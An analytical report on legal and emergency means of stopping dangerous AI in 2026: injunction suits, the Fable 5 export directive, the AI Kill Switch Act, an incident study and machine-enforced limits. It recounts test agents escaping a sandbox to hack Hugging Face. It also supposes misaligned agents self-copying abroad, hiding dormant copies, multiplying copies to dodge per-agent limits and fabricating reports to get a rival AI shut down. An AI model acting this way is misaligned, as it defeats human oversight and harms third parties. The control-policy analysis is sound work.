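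Florida has little trouble establishing standing. State law authorises the attorney general to enforce the consumer-protection act in the public interest, so Uthmeier does not have to show that OpenAI harmed his office.

The nonprofits have to show more. Since 2004, a private plaintiff suing under California's Unfair Competition Law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. The California Supreme Court made this easier in 2023, when it ruled that an organisation can count staff time it diverted to fight a practice that threatened its mission, as long as the time was not spent on the lawsuit. A group that had already assigned staff to deal with the harm from AI agents might qualify.

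Public nuisance is a harder claim for the nonprofits because a private plaintiff normally needs a special injury, different in kind from what everyone else suffers. Human extinction would injure everyone in the same way, so the largest risk in the complaint doesn't meet this requirement. The nonprofits would have to rely on a much smaller injury, such as the cost of recovering from a particular hack.

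A plaintiff also needs a cause of action, meaning a legal rule that the defendant has broken or is about to break. California's law covers anyone who "proposes to engage" in unfair competition, so the nonprofits need not wait until a model is finished, but they must still identify what makes building it unlawful. Hacking is a crime, although prosecutors normally have to prove that a person did it knowingly. No statute forbids a company from building superintelligence. A 2025 California law requires the largest developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents, which suggests that legislators expected development to continue.

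Florida's claims are a poor match for the ban on development it wants. If OpenAI misled parents about ChatGPT, a judge can order it to stop misleading them, but that hardly justifies a ban on training a model that no Floridian has used. The June complaint asked the court to stop OpenAI's practices "in the State of Florida", but a ban on development would govern what the San Francisco company does everywhere. The nuisance claim fits the ban better, if Florida can show that building models without outside checks endangers Floridians.

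Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime* reports that OpenAI's defences in three federal suits over a 2025 shooting at Florida State University include arguments that ChatGPT is not a product and that chatbots are not liable when criminals use factual information. These arguments would not help OpenAI much in a case over the Hugging Face intrusion, because its own agents did the damage.

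### How likely the harm has to be

The *Winter* test, which requires a showing that harm is likely, binds federal courts, but both cases are in state courts. Florida's appeals courts have presumed irreparable harm when a government sues to protect public health or safety. If the judge applies that presumption, Uthmeier may not have to prove that a catastrophe is likely, though he must still show a substantial likelihood of winning.

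In California, a judge weighs the plaintiffs' chance of winning against the harm that each side would suffer before trial, on a sliding scale like the one Justice Ginsburg favoured. The judge can give more weight to a small chance of an enormous loss than *Winter* allows, but only harm before trial counts. A forecast of harm in 2035 would not support a preliminary injunction in 2026 unless the step that makes the harm unavoidable might come before trial.

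US judges have occasionally dealt with similar fears. In 2008 two men sued in Hawaii to stop the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva, because they thought it might create a black hole that would swallow the Earth. A judge dismissed the case. In 2010, when the collider had already been running for months, the Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal, holding that speculative fear of future harm did not give the plaintiffs standing.

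In 1979, by contrast, Robert Warren, a federal judge in Wisconsin, stopped the magazine *The Progressive* from publishing an article about how hydrogen bombs work. He doubted that the article would let anyone build a bomb at once. But he reasoned that wrongly allowing publication could pave the way for "thermonuclear annihilation for us all", which he thought worse than the serious infringement of free-speech rights that would result from wrongly blocking it. The order lasted about six months, until others published similar information and the government dropped the case.

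Warren had a government plaintiff and a statute that covered the conduct, and the collider's opponents had neither. Florida is a government plaintiff and arguably has such a statute. The nonprofits have no government behind them, but they have better evidence than the collider's opponents did. AI companies have reported real incidents and warned of worse, whereas physicists at the collider had concluded that it was safe.

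A third case suggests a more modest approach. In 1984 Judge John Sirica blocked a field test of genetically engineered bacteria because the responsible federal agency had not properly assessed the environmental effects. An appeals court upheld the block on that experiment the next year. Both courts had to decide only whether the agency had done the assessment that federal law required, not whether the bacteria were dangerous. Florida's request for independent guardrails is similar, but Florida has to persuade the judge to create a duty, whereas Sirica was enforcing one that Congress had already enacted.

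### What the order would cost, and what it would prevent

An expected-cost calculation makes an injunction seem easy to justify. The order is worthwhile if its cost is less than the loss from a catastrophe multiplied by the reduction in the catastrophe's probability. For example, if the loss would be $100 trillion and a year's halt would cost $200 billion, the order is worthwhile when it lowers the probability by more than 0.2 percentage points.

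The difficulty is estimating *d*, because a judge who accepts that the risk is large still has to ask how much of it this particular order would remove. All the figures in the table are invented, including the 25 percent risk of catastrophe.

| Effect of the order on the risk | Change in probability | Expected benefit | After subtracting the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removes a twentieth of it | −1.25 points | $1.25 trillion | Gain of $1.05 trillion |
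| Removes a hundredth | −0.25 points | $250 billion | Gain of $50 billion |
| Removes a two-hundredth | −0.125 points | $125 billion | Loss of $75 billion |
| Adds a hundredth, because a less careful developer takes the lead | +0.25 points | Minus $250 billion | Loss of $450 billion |

The order Florida requested would bind only OpenAI, so rivals could continue development while OpenAI stopped. The nonprofits sued five companies, which partly solves this problem, but the order they requested would not bind a developer in China. Halting five companies would also cause greater losses if the judge turned out to be wrong.

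OpenAI's pause affects both sides of the balance of hardships. An order to continue the voluntary pause would burden OpenAI less than an unexpected ban on training. But OpenAI can argue that the order is unnecessary because training has stopped. Courts are wary of that argument when the defendant is free to start again, and OpenAI has said that it intends to.

Companies that slow down together also run a legal risk. An antitrust suit filed in September accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally coordinating a slowdown at the possible expense of paying subscribers, according to Scripps News' *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). A court order requiring each company to stop would carry much less legal risk for them than a private agreement.

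Both sides can argue that the public interest favours them. The plaintiffs point to safety. The companies can point to the benefits of better models and to the position of President Trump, who, Swenson reports, has favoured rapid development to stay ahead of China and has so far let the companies police themselves. In *Winter*, the Supreme Court deferred to the Navy's judgment about its own training. A state judge has less reason to defer to a general preference for speed, but might still hesitate to halt an industry that the federal government wants to grow.

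The security requirement could keep the nonprofits from getting a preliminary injunction. California requires private plaintiffs who win one to post security to cover the losses that a mistaken order would cause. According to Florida's complaint, OpenAI's valuation had passed $850 billion. If a halt cost the company just 1 percent of that, the loss would be $8.5 billion, and four other companies would make their own claims. No charity could post that much. Florida's rules let a judge excuse the state from posting security, so the attorney general could get an order that the nonprofits could not afford. The nonprofits could instead wait for a final injunction after trial, which requires no security, but that would take years.

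### What the companies' own warnings are worth

Both sets of plaintiffs use the companies' own statements against them. Florida's lawyers argue that the defendants have "publicly endorsed" the injunction and asked the government to "tie them to the mast", like Odysseus, who had his sailors bind him so that he couldn't steer towards the Sirens. The nonprofits quote Altman's 2015 remark that AI "will probably most likely lead to the end of the world", and cite Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who put the risk of things going "really, really badly" at about 25 percent.

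A court can generally hear such statements, because the rule against second-hand evidence does not exclude a party's own words when they are offered against it, but they may prove little. Altman's remark is more than ten years old, and he went on to predict that people would build great companies in the meantime. It sounds more like a dark joke than a finding about any model. Amodei's figure is a serious estimate by someone who knows the technology well, but it covers the whole future of AI, including what other companies and governments do. A judge could not work out from it how much of the 25 percent would disappear if Anthropic stopped training.

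An AI company's warning that AI could end the world is only partly a statement against its own interest, so the usual reason for believing such statements, that few people would make them up, applies only partly. The warning may scare customers, but it also signals to investors that the product is extraordinarily powerful, and it can support a call for rules that small rivals could not afford to meet. A company that supports rules binding everyone has also not consented to an injunction against it alone, which would leave its competitors free to continue.

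The companies' warnings still help to show that the risk is credible, though they do much less to show that harm is imminent. A company that has described a danger for years cannot easily tell a judge that nobody could have foreseen it or that its opponents invented it.

Specific admissions are stronger evidence than forecasts. If OpenAI concedes that its agents broke into another company's systems and that it took days to trace them, a judge does not need a theory of superintelligence to see that something similar could happen again. On 24 August the Alabama Attorney General (2026) announced a subpoena to OpenAI over the Hugging Face intrusion, and investigators may find more evidence of this kind. A judge would learn more from internal test results and emails than from anything an executive has said on stage.

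If every candid estimate of risk is used as evidence in court, company lawyers will tell executives to stop giving them, and the public will learn less about the risk. For a similar reason, courts usually refuse to treat a safety improvement made after an accident as proof that the company was at fault. A judge could likewise give more weight to what the models did than to their makers' candid warnings.

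### Whether to wait for proof

The best argument for courts to act now is that proof of the danger may come only with the harm itself. A court can award damages after a factory explosion, but no court could repair the loss of human control over AI, and there might be no functioning court to ask. Requiring proof that harm is likely and imminent therefore rules out an order to halt development in the one case where no other remedy would work. Courts can also act quickly enough during development. Training a large model can take months, so an order that took several weeks could still arrive before training ended. Once the model had copied itself to servers abroad, even a ruling within an hour might be too late.

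Opponents can reply that this reasoning has no natural limit. Anyone who can describe a large enough disaster could use it to stop a vaccine or a power station, and the collider case shows that sincere people do bring such claims. Experts disagree enormously about AI risk, and a county judge has no staff to investigate who is right. The judge also hears only from the parties, although the order would affect hospitals, researchers and customers outside the case. Legislators can hear from all of them, set a threshold for dangerous models and revise it as they learn more. They can also create agencies that can order a halt. The incoming Congress may do some of this, since the Democrats who won control in November have stressed the need to regulate AI.

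The second argument is stronger against the nonprofits' request for a general halt than against an order based on something OpenAI has already done. A general halt would require a judge to decide what counts as superintelligence and when it is safe enough to build. But forbidding a company to test agents on an internet-connected network, after those agents have hacked someone, is an ordinary decision about repeated harm.

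A judge could also preserve the court's ability to act later without ruling now on whether the forecast is right. The Florida court could require OpenAI to give 30 days' notice before it resumes training its most capable models, and to show its new safeguards to an independent expert under seal. This would be a small burden on OpenAI if it already planned to wait for the safeguards. Florida would not have to find out for itself that training had restarted, and its lawyers would have a month to prepare an application. But notice depends on OpenAI knowing what its systems are doing, and some of the incidents in Florida's motion happened without its knowledge.

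## Emergency stops ordered without a court

Some of the quickest stops of 2026 did not involve a judge. In June a government letter took two AI models offline in an evening, and in July a company drove intruding AI agents out of its own computers. Stopping an AI without a court saves the time it takes to persuade a judge, but it also means that no judge checks whether the stop is justified.

### The intrusion at Hugging Face

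In July 2026 OpenAI was testing its models' hacking abilities with some safeguards reduced. Hundreds of agents escaped the test environment, reached the open internet and compromised systems at Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data. Hugging Face's security staff and its own AI agents detected and stopped the activity, Perez reports, and OpenAI traced it to its own test four days later.

No injunction could have stopped the intrusion in time. Hugging Face could have sued John Does, as Microsoft did against botnets, and a quick judge might have signed an order the same day. But no judge could have ordered OpenAI to stop its agents until somebody traced the intrusion, and by then it was over. Until then, OpenAI did not know that it needed to stop them. An order allowing Hugging Face to cut off access to its own systems would have added nothing, because it could already do that without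 anyone's permission.

This kind of self-defence works only on computers the defender controls. Hugging Face could remove the agents from its own systems but could not switch them off at OpenAI, so they could have moved on to another victim. If the agents had been running on servers rented by a front company, someone would have had to persuade or order the cloud provider to act.

### The directive against Fable 5

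Anthropic released its Fable 5 model to the public on 9 June 2026. Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went only to selected cyber-defenders and infrastructure firms. Three days later the US government forced both offline. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) reconstructs most of this timeline, and Anthropic gave the exact time of the letter.

| Eastern time | Event |
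|---|---|
| Thursday 11 June, night | Amazon tells officials about a way around the model's safeguards |
| Friday 12 June, early | Officials spend hours asking Anthropic to withdraw the model, without success |
| 1:00 p.m. | By phone, the government gives Anthropic 90 minutes to take both models down |
| 5:21 p.m. | Anthropic receives a written directive |
| About 10:00 p.m. | Users lose access to Fable 5 |

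The 90 minutes ran out at 2:30 p.m. with Fable 5 still online. The phone call came with no written order, and the shutdown followed only after the letter. Still, the government went from Amazon's report to a worldwide shutdown in only about a day.

The letter came from the Commerce Department, which controls exports of sensitive technology. Rozenshtein (2026) explains in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* that the department can send a company an "is informed" letter, which requires it to get a licence before exporting something. The requirement applies immediately, without the public consultation that new regulations normally need. The department had used such letters to block sales of advanced chips to China, but nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before.

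The directive barred only foreign nationals, but Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign, so it withdrew the models from everyone. A judge could have asked about this problem before signing an order, and might have given the company time to find a narrower way to comply.

A judge would also have asked whether the law applied. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as Russia and China, but the letter covered foreign nationals from every country. The department had treated cloud computing as a service outside its export rules. Someone who sends Fable 5 a question receives an answer but not the model, so it is doubtful that anything has been exported. The essay calls the legal basis "novel and uncertain".

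Anthropic also objected to the evidence. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company said that the letter gave no details of the security concern. It had reviewed a report that it believed was behind the directive. According to the company, the technique consisted mainly of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and it had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Anthropic argued that no developer can make a model's safeguards perfect, so applying the same standard to everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments".

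Officials disagreed. David Sacks, formerly the White House's lead adviser on AI, said that the technique was enough to make a cyber weapon work, and that Anthropic had refused either to fix the problem or to withdraw the model. In Axios' *They screwed us* (2026), officials also complained that the company had failed to honour a recent executive order on cybersecurity. That complaint is weak because the order set up only voluntary reviews of new models and, as Perez notes, stated that it did not authorise compulsory ones.

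Anthropic restored access in stages after training a filter that blocked the technique. Fable 5 was available worldwide again on 1 July, 19 days after the directive. The outcome partly supports each side. Anthropic could evidently fix the problem, so officials had reason to ask for a fix sooner. But the government let the model return after a fairly narrow repair, which suggests the danger was also narrow.

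### Landsbanki and the Boeing 737 MAX

Governments used emergency stops long before anyone wanted one for AI. At 10:00 a.m. on 8 October 2008, the British Treasury ordered a freeze on the UK assets of Landsbanki, a failed Icelandic bank, effective ten minutes later. About 300,000 people in Britain had some £4 billion in the bank's online accounts, and the Treasury wanted to keep the British branch's money from flowing back to Iceland.

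The Treasury could order a freeze if it reasonably believed that somebody had acted, or was likely to act, to the detriment of the British economy. It did not have to meet the courts' test for a freezing order. It used an anti-terrorism law passed in 2001, although its reasons were economic. As with the Fable 5 directive, officials in a hurry used a power that legislators had mostly discussed in another context.

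The ten minutes cover only the last step of the Treasury's response. The Treasury was responding partly to emergency legislation that Iceland had passed the day before. Both Houses of Parliament had to approve the order, and they did on 28 October, 20 days after it took effect. The government revoked it the following year.

Aviation regulators were almost as quick after a Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, and they acted before anyone had established the cause. China grounded the model the next day, Europe on 12 March and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) on 13 March. The FAA's order applied at once, though it let aircraft already in the air complete their flights.

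But another 737 MAX had crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, more than four months before the FAA grounded the aircraft. The second crash killed 157 people. Even a regulator that can act within a day must first recognise that it should. Recognition was also slow in the Binance theft, in which the attackers had access for nine days before anyone raised an alarm.

The FAA lifted the grounding in November 2020, after 20 months. It had required specific changes to each aircraft, including new software, before that aircraft could fly again, rather than setting a return date in advance. Perez points out that rules for stopping AI contain almost nothing about when a system may restart.

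Grounding aeroplanes is also much easier than stopping software. Each aeroplane has a registration number and a known operator, and it has to land. A misaligned AI could have copies that nobody has listed, so a regulator might shut down the known copies and miss the others.

### A study of 1,213 incidents

Perez, a law professor at Bar-Ilan University in Israel, tried to find out who stops harmful AI systems. The study uses the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms and near misses involving AI. The May 2026 version held 1,480 incidents going back to 2003. Perez used 80 of them to develop a set of coding rules, then had two AI models, Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's Codex, apply the rules to the remaining 1,400 without access to each other's answers.

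The models first classified incidents by whether AI was central to the harm, which removed 187 and left 1,213. They then recorded what had stopped the system, if anything had, and whether a stop would have been feasible. Withdrawal of a product by a company after the harm was complete did not count as a stop.

Nobody stopped the system in 972 incidents, about 80 percent. The other 241 divide as follows.

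| What stopped the system | Incidents | Share of stops |
|---|---|---|
| A private decision, such as a developer withdrawing its product | 76 | 32% |
| An order from an agency or another part of the executive | 58 | 24% |
| A court order | 41 | 17% |
| A platform or cloud provider cutting the system off | 34 | 14% |
| An automatic cutoff inside the system | 32 | 13% |

Companies and their infrastructure providers made 110 of the stops, more than two and a half times as many as courts. The private stops include Microsoft's withdrawal of its chatbot Tay in 2016, within a day of its first racist posts. The court orders include a Brazilian ruling against facial recognition in the São Paulo metro and an Italian ruling against the way Deliveroo ranked its riders. Neither ruling responded to an emergency such as an AI emptying a bank account.

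The two models agreed on what had stopped the system in about 80 percent of cases, which sounds better than it is. Most incidents had no stop, so two coders would often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement *o* with the agreement expected by chance *e*:

kappa = (*o* − *e*) / (1 − *e*)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Perez reports a kappa of 0.46 for this question, which implies that chance alone would have produced agreement in about 63 percent of cases. The models agreed in only 60 percent of cases on whether a stop had been feasible, with a kappa of 0.32.

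Perez settled disagreements under rules fixed in advance. Settling the contested cases the other way would raise the share of cases with no stop to about 86 percent and reduce the number of stops from 241 to roughly 170. Perez also rechecked 24 difficult cases on which both models had agreed and changed the coding of five.

The sample is a bigger problem because the database contains only incidents that somebody noticed and reported. A bank that quietly blocks a rogue program has no reason to publicise it, so the true share of private and automatic stops could be much higher. Half of the incidents date from 2024 or later, and public harms such as deepfakes are probably overrepresented. Only 120 of the 1,213 incidents involved AI agents, and only two involved a system that resisted being stopped.

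Perez also found that people stopped agents more often than simpler tools, in 32 percent of incidents compared with 18 percent. That is mildly encouraging, but the models were less consistent in judging how autonomous a system was. The counts support the view that courts are seldom the first to step in. But they cover only who stopped a system, not how quickly, so they can't show how many of the 41 court orders could have been more useful if a judge had acted faster.

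### What the AI Kill Switch Act would allow

US officials used export controls against Fable 5 partly because Congress had given them no power designed to stop an AI. A bill introduced on 23 July 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face incident, would create such a power. Its sponsors are Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican.

The U.S. House of Representatives' *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) applies to AI systems whose development used computing power worth more than $100 million at market prices. It covers companies that offer such a system to others and earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. These companies would have to keep the ability to cut off users, suspend accounts and shut the system down, and they would have to report serious incidents within 15 days of learning about them.

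The Secretary of Homeland Security could order a company to slow or shut down a system after determining that a "covered incident" had occurred. There are four kinds:

- The system or someone else sabotages a lawful instruction to shut it down.
- The system does something its developer or operator did not intend, and at least ten people die or the economic damage reaches $100 million.
- The system hides an ability, intention or action from monitoring.
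- The system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, which the bill calls a loss-of-control scenario.

None of these counts if it happens during structured testing. The Secretary would have to consult the Commerce Secretary and the Director of National Intelligence, and the order would have to be proportionate. The company would have to preserve the model and its records, which could later serve as evidence.

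A company that defied an order could face a penalty of up to $20 million a day, after notice and a hearing. Anthropic's revenue in early 2026 was running at nearly $20 billion a year, or about $55 million a day, so the maximum penalty would take more than a third of its daily revenue. Other violations carry penalties of up to $2 million a day.

The company could ask the Secretary to reconsider within 48 hours, but it would have to obey the order in the meantime. If the Secretary did not answer within five days, the request would fail. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill sets no deadline for that court to rule. It also sets no expiry date for the order, unlike the rule on temporary restraining orders.

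The bill would probably not have covered either of that summer's events. Amazon had shown that a user could get around a model's safeguards, which is not one of the bill's four kinds of incident. The Hugging Face intrusion began in a test and involved an unreleased OpenAI model, as Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out. A lawyer could argue that the test ended when the agents reached the open internet, because the bill defines red-teaming as happening in a controlled environment. But the power applies only to companies that offer the system to others.

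The revenue threshold creates another gap. If misaligned agents copied themselves to servers rented by a small front company, that company would not have earned $500 million from the model. The Secretary could order the original developer to shut down its own copies but could not use this power against the front company's cloud provider. The public emergency power over infrastructure that Perez proposes would suit this case better.

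In other respects the bill is very broad. Software often does things its makers did not intend, and the loss-of-control trigger requires no damage, so a Secretary who disliked a company could probably find an incident that met the definition.

The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November. Lieu, whom House Democrats had just elected to their fourth-highest post, wanted it passed before the end of the year. Its prospects in the Senate looked poor. In September, Senator John Kennedy planned a bill that would also require a shutdown mechanism, but senators from both parties expected no AI legislation to advance, according to *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday* (Stanciuc, 2026). Senator Mark Warner said Congress acts only after "a holy heck moment".

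### When stopping first is worth the risk of a mistake

Whether officials should wait for a judge depends partly on how long a mistaken stop would last. Suppose that acting at once avoids *h* hours of harm at a cost of *L* an hour if the danger is real. If it isn't, the stop costs *C* a day for *d* days until somebody lifts it. If *p* is the probability that the danger is real, stopping first has the lower expected cost when:

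*p* × *L* × *h* > (1 − *p*) × *C* × *d*

A quick review after an emergency stop lets officials act on weaker evidence. In an invented example, a court would need 24 hours to order a stop, the AI would do $10 million of damage an hour, and a mistaken stop would cost its developer and customers $20 million a day. If a mistake would last 19 days, as long as Fable 5 was restricted, officials should be at least 61 percent sure that a stop is justified before they act. If a judge could correct it within two days, 14 percent would be enough.

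The formula assumes that a judge would have spotted the mistake beforehand, which is optimistic when the evidence is technical and secret. It is also a poor guide when the feared harm, *L*, is enormous, because almost any suspicion would then justify a stop. A law therefore still needs to set a minimum standard of evidence.

A mistaken shutdown harms others besides the developer. CEPA, a policy institute, points out that the Fable 5 shutdown was meant to keep hackers from misusing the models but also took them away from people defending computer systems. Lawfare describes a loss of trust among AI users worldwide that will be hard to repair, and notes that a Japanese developer promoted its own model as free of "the risk of export controls". Safety officials who want foreign companies to rely on systems with a working off switch will make that less likely if they use the switch carelessly.

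Even a justified stop can cause damage if people carry it out badly. In July 2013 a locomotive caught fire on a parked oil train in Quebec. Firefighters shut down the engine, which had been supplying air to the brakes. The train later rolled into the town of Lac-Mégantic, where fire and explosions killed 47 people. Shutting down AI agents that run payrolls or power networks could cause a similar problem if they were halfway through a task. Under the AI Kill Switch Act, the Secretary is to consider this risk and the use of backup systems.

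Abuse is harder to deal with than error. A judge had already found that the government's February ban on Anthropic's products was probably punishment for the company's public criticism. In June the same administration shut down Anthropic's best models with a letter that disclosed no finding. That does not prove retaliation, because Amazon and at least five other companies had raised concerns. But a person familiar with the matter told Axios that companies would now avoid crossing the White House. The Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets* objects that officials can suspend a flagship product under criteria the public has never seen.

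Misaligned agents could also exploit the power to order emergency stops. They might fabricate a convincing report that a rival AI, perhaps one helping to track them, had a dangerous flaw, and send it to officials through a company the officials trusted. If the government stopped the rival AI within a day and kept the evidence secret, nobody outside the government could expose the fabrication, and the agents would have removed an opponent without a court hearing.

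### What a court can add afterwards

A judge who reviews a stop after it takes effect can require the government to produce its evidence and can cancel an order that goes too far. Perez reports that when Judge Feldman blocked the first drilling ban after the *Deepwater Horizon* spill, he faulted the government for treating every deepwater rig as if it were as dangerous as the one that had failed. A judge might likewise have asked why a flaw in one model's filters required Anthropic to exclude its foreign engineers, some of whom might have been needed to fix it.

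Anthropic got Fable 5 back by repairing it and negotiating, before a court could easily have helped. Anthropic's injunction against the February ban had taken 27 days, eight days longer than the whole Fable 5 dispute. Legion Legaltech, a legal technology company, challenged the directive in court on 23 June, 11 days after the shutdown and a week before the restrictions ended.

Review under the AI Kill Switch Act could be slower still, because it would go to the appeals court that took 206 days to rule on the Defense Department's designation of Anthropic. A company whose only product was stopped might not survive that long. War on the Rocks has published a proposal for a narrower emergency power, with written findings, strict time limits and judicial review. Congress could also copy Rule 65 and let an emergency order lapse after 14 days unless a judge extended it, which would still allow the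 government to act within hours.

Courts can also decide who is responsible once the danger has passed. *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026) reports that California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face incident and other alleged cyberattacks. The state alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested highly capable models without adequate safeguards. The suit came nearly four months after OpenAI disclosed the intrusion, too late to protect Hugging Face, but it may lead OpenAI and its competitors to run safer tests.

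### Legal limits checked by machine

People could also set some legal limits before an agent starts work and let software enforce them. Blycha and colleagues propose a system in which every AI agent is tied to a person or company that is responsible for it. A machine-readable legal document would set out what the agent may do, and software would check each action the agent attempted against that document. The system also includes a way to revoke the agent's authority, which they call a legal kill switch.

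The benefit would be greatest in cases like the $100 million account described at the start of this report. At $10 million an hour, an agent could empty it in ten hours, long before a 52-hour legal response took effect. Suppose the bank's software let no more than $50,000 a day go to new recipients. The agent could then take about $150,000 in 52 hours, and it would need 2,000 days to empty the account. The limit would give a court time to act while almost all the money was still there.

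Such a limit has to apply to the account, not to each agent. Otherwise an agent could make 2,000 copies of itself, each with its own $50,000 allowance, and empty the account in a day.

Other legal rules are much harder to automate. A program can compare a payment with $50,000, but it cannot easily decide whether a contract is fair or a business is a front. The proposal allows for clauses that software has to interpret and could get wrong. If another AI interpreted them, a misaligned agent might learn how to mislead it.

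The scheme is also limited by participants outside the framework, as Blycha and colleagues acknowledge, and misaligned agents would look for suppliers and banks that had not joined. Requiring registration for all commercial activity would leave fewer such businesses, but it would give great power to whoever ran the registry. An official who could revoke an agent's registration without a hearing would have the same kind of power that Anthropic objected to in June. The proposal leaves open the registry's governance, a formal account of possible attacks and real-world testing.

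An agent might alter or bypass a check installed on a computer it controls. Perez argues for gates and permissions outside the agent that work without its cooperation. A bank's payment system is one place to put them, because the agent can't move the money without it. Token issuers used similar control over their own systems to freeze most of the recovered Binance money.

Automatic limits may not be enough against an AI that is trying to defeat them. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (Gruetzemacher, 2026) recommends automatic circuit breakers, like those that halt trading when share prices crash, mainly for accidents. An accident tends to end once the systems involved are disconnected, but a hostile AI will adapt. For a hostile AI, Gruetzemacher recommends increasingly severe measures that people authorise one at a time, up to shutting down networks or power supplies.

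Both approaches could apply to the same incident. A payment limit does little harm if it is triggered by mistake, so it can act in milliseconds without anyone's approval. Shutting down a region's data centres could endanger hospital patients, so somebody should have to justify it first. Gruetzemacher also warns against lifting such measures too early, because the AI may have hidden dormant copies that start up again once the network returns.
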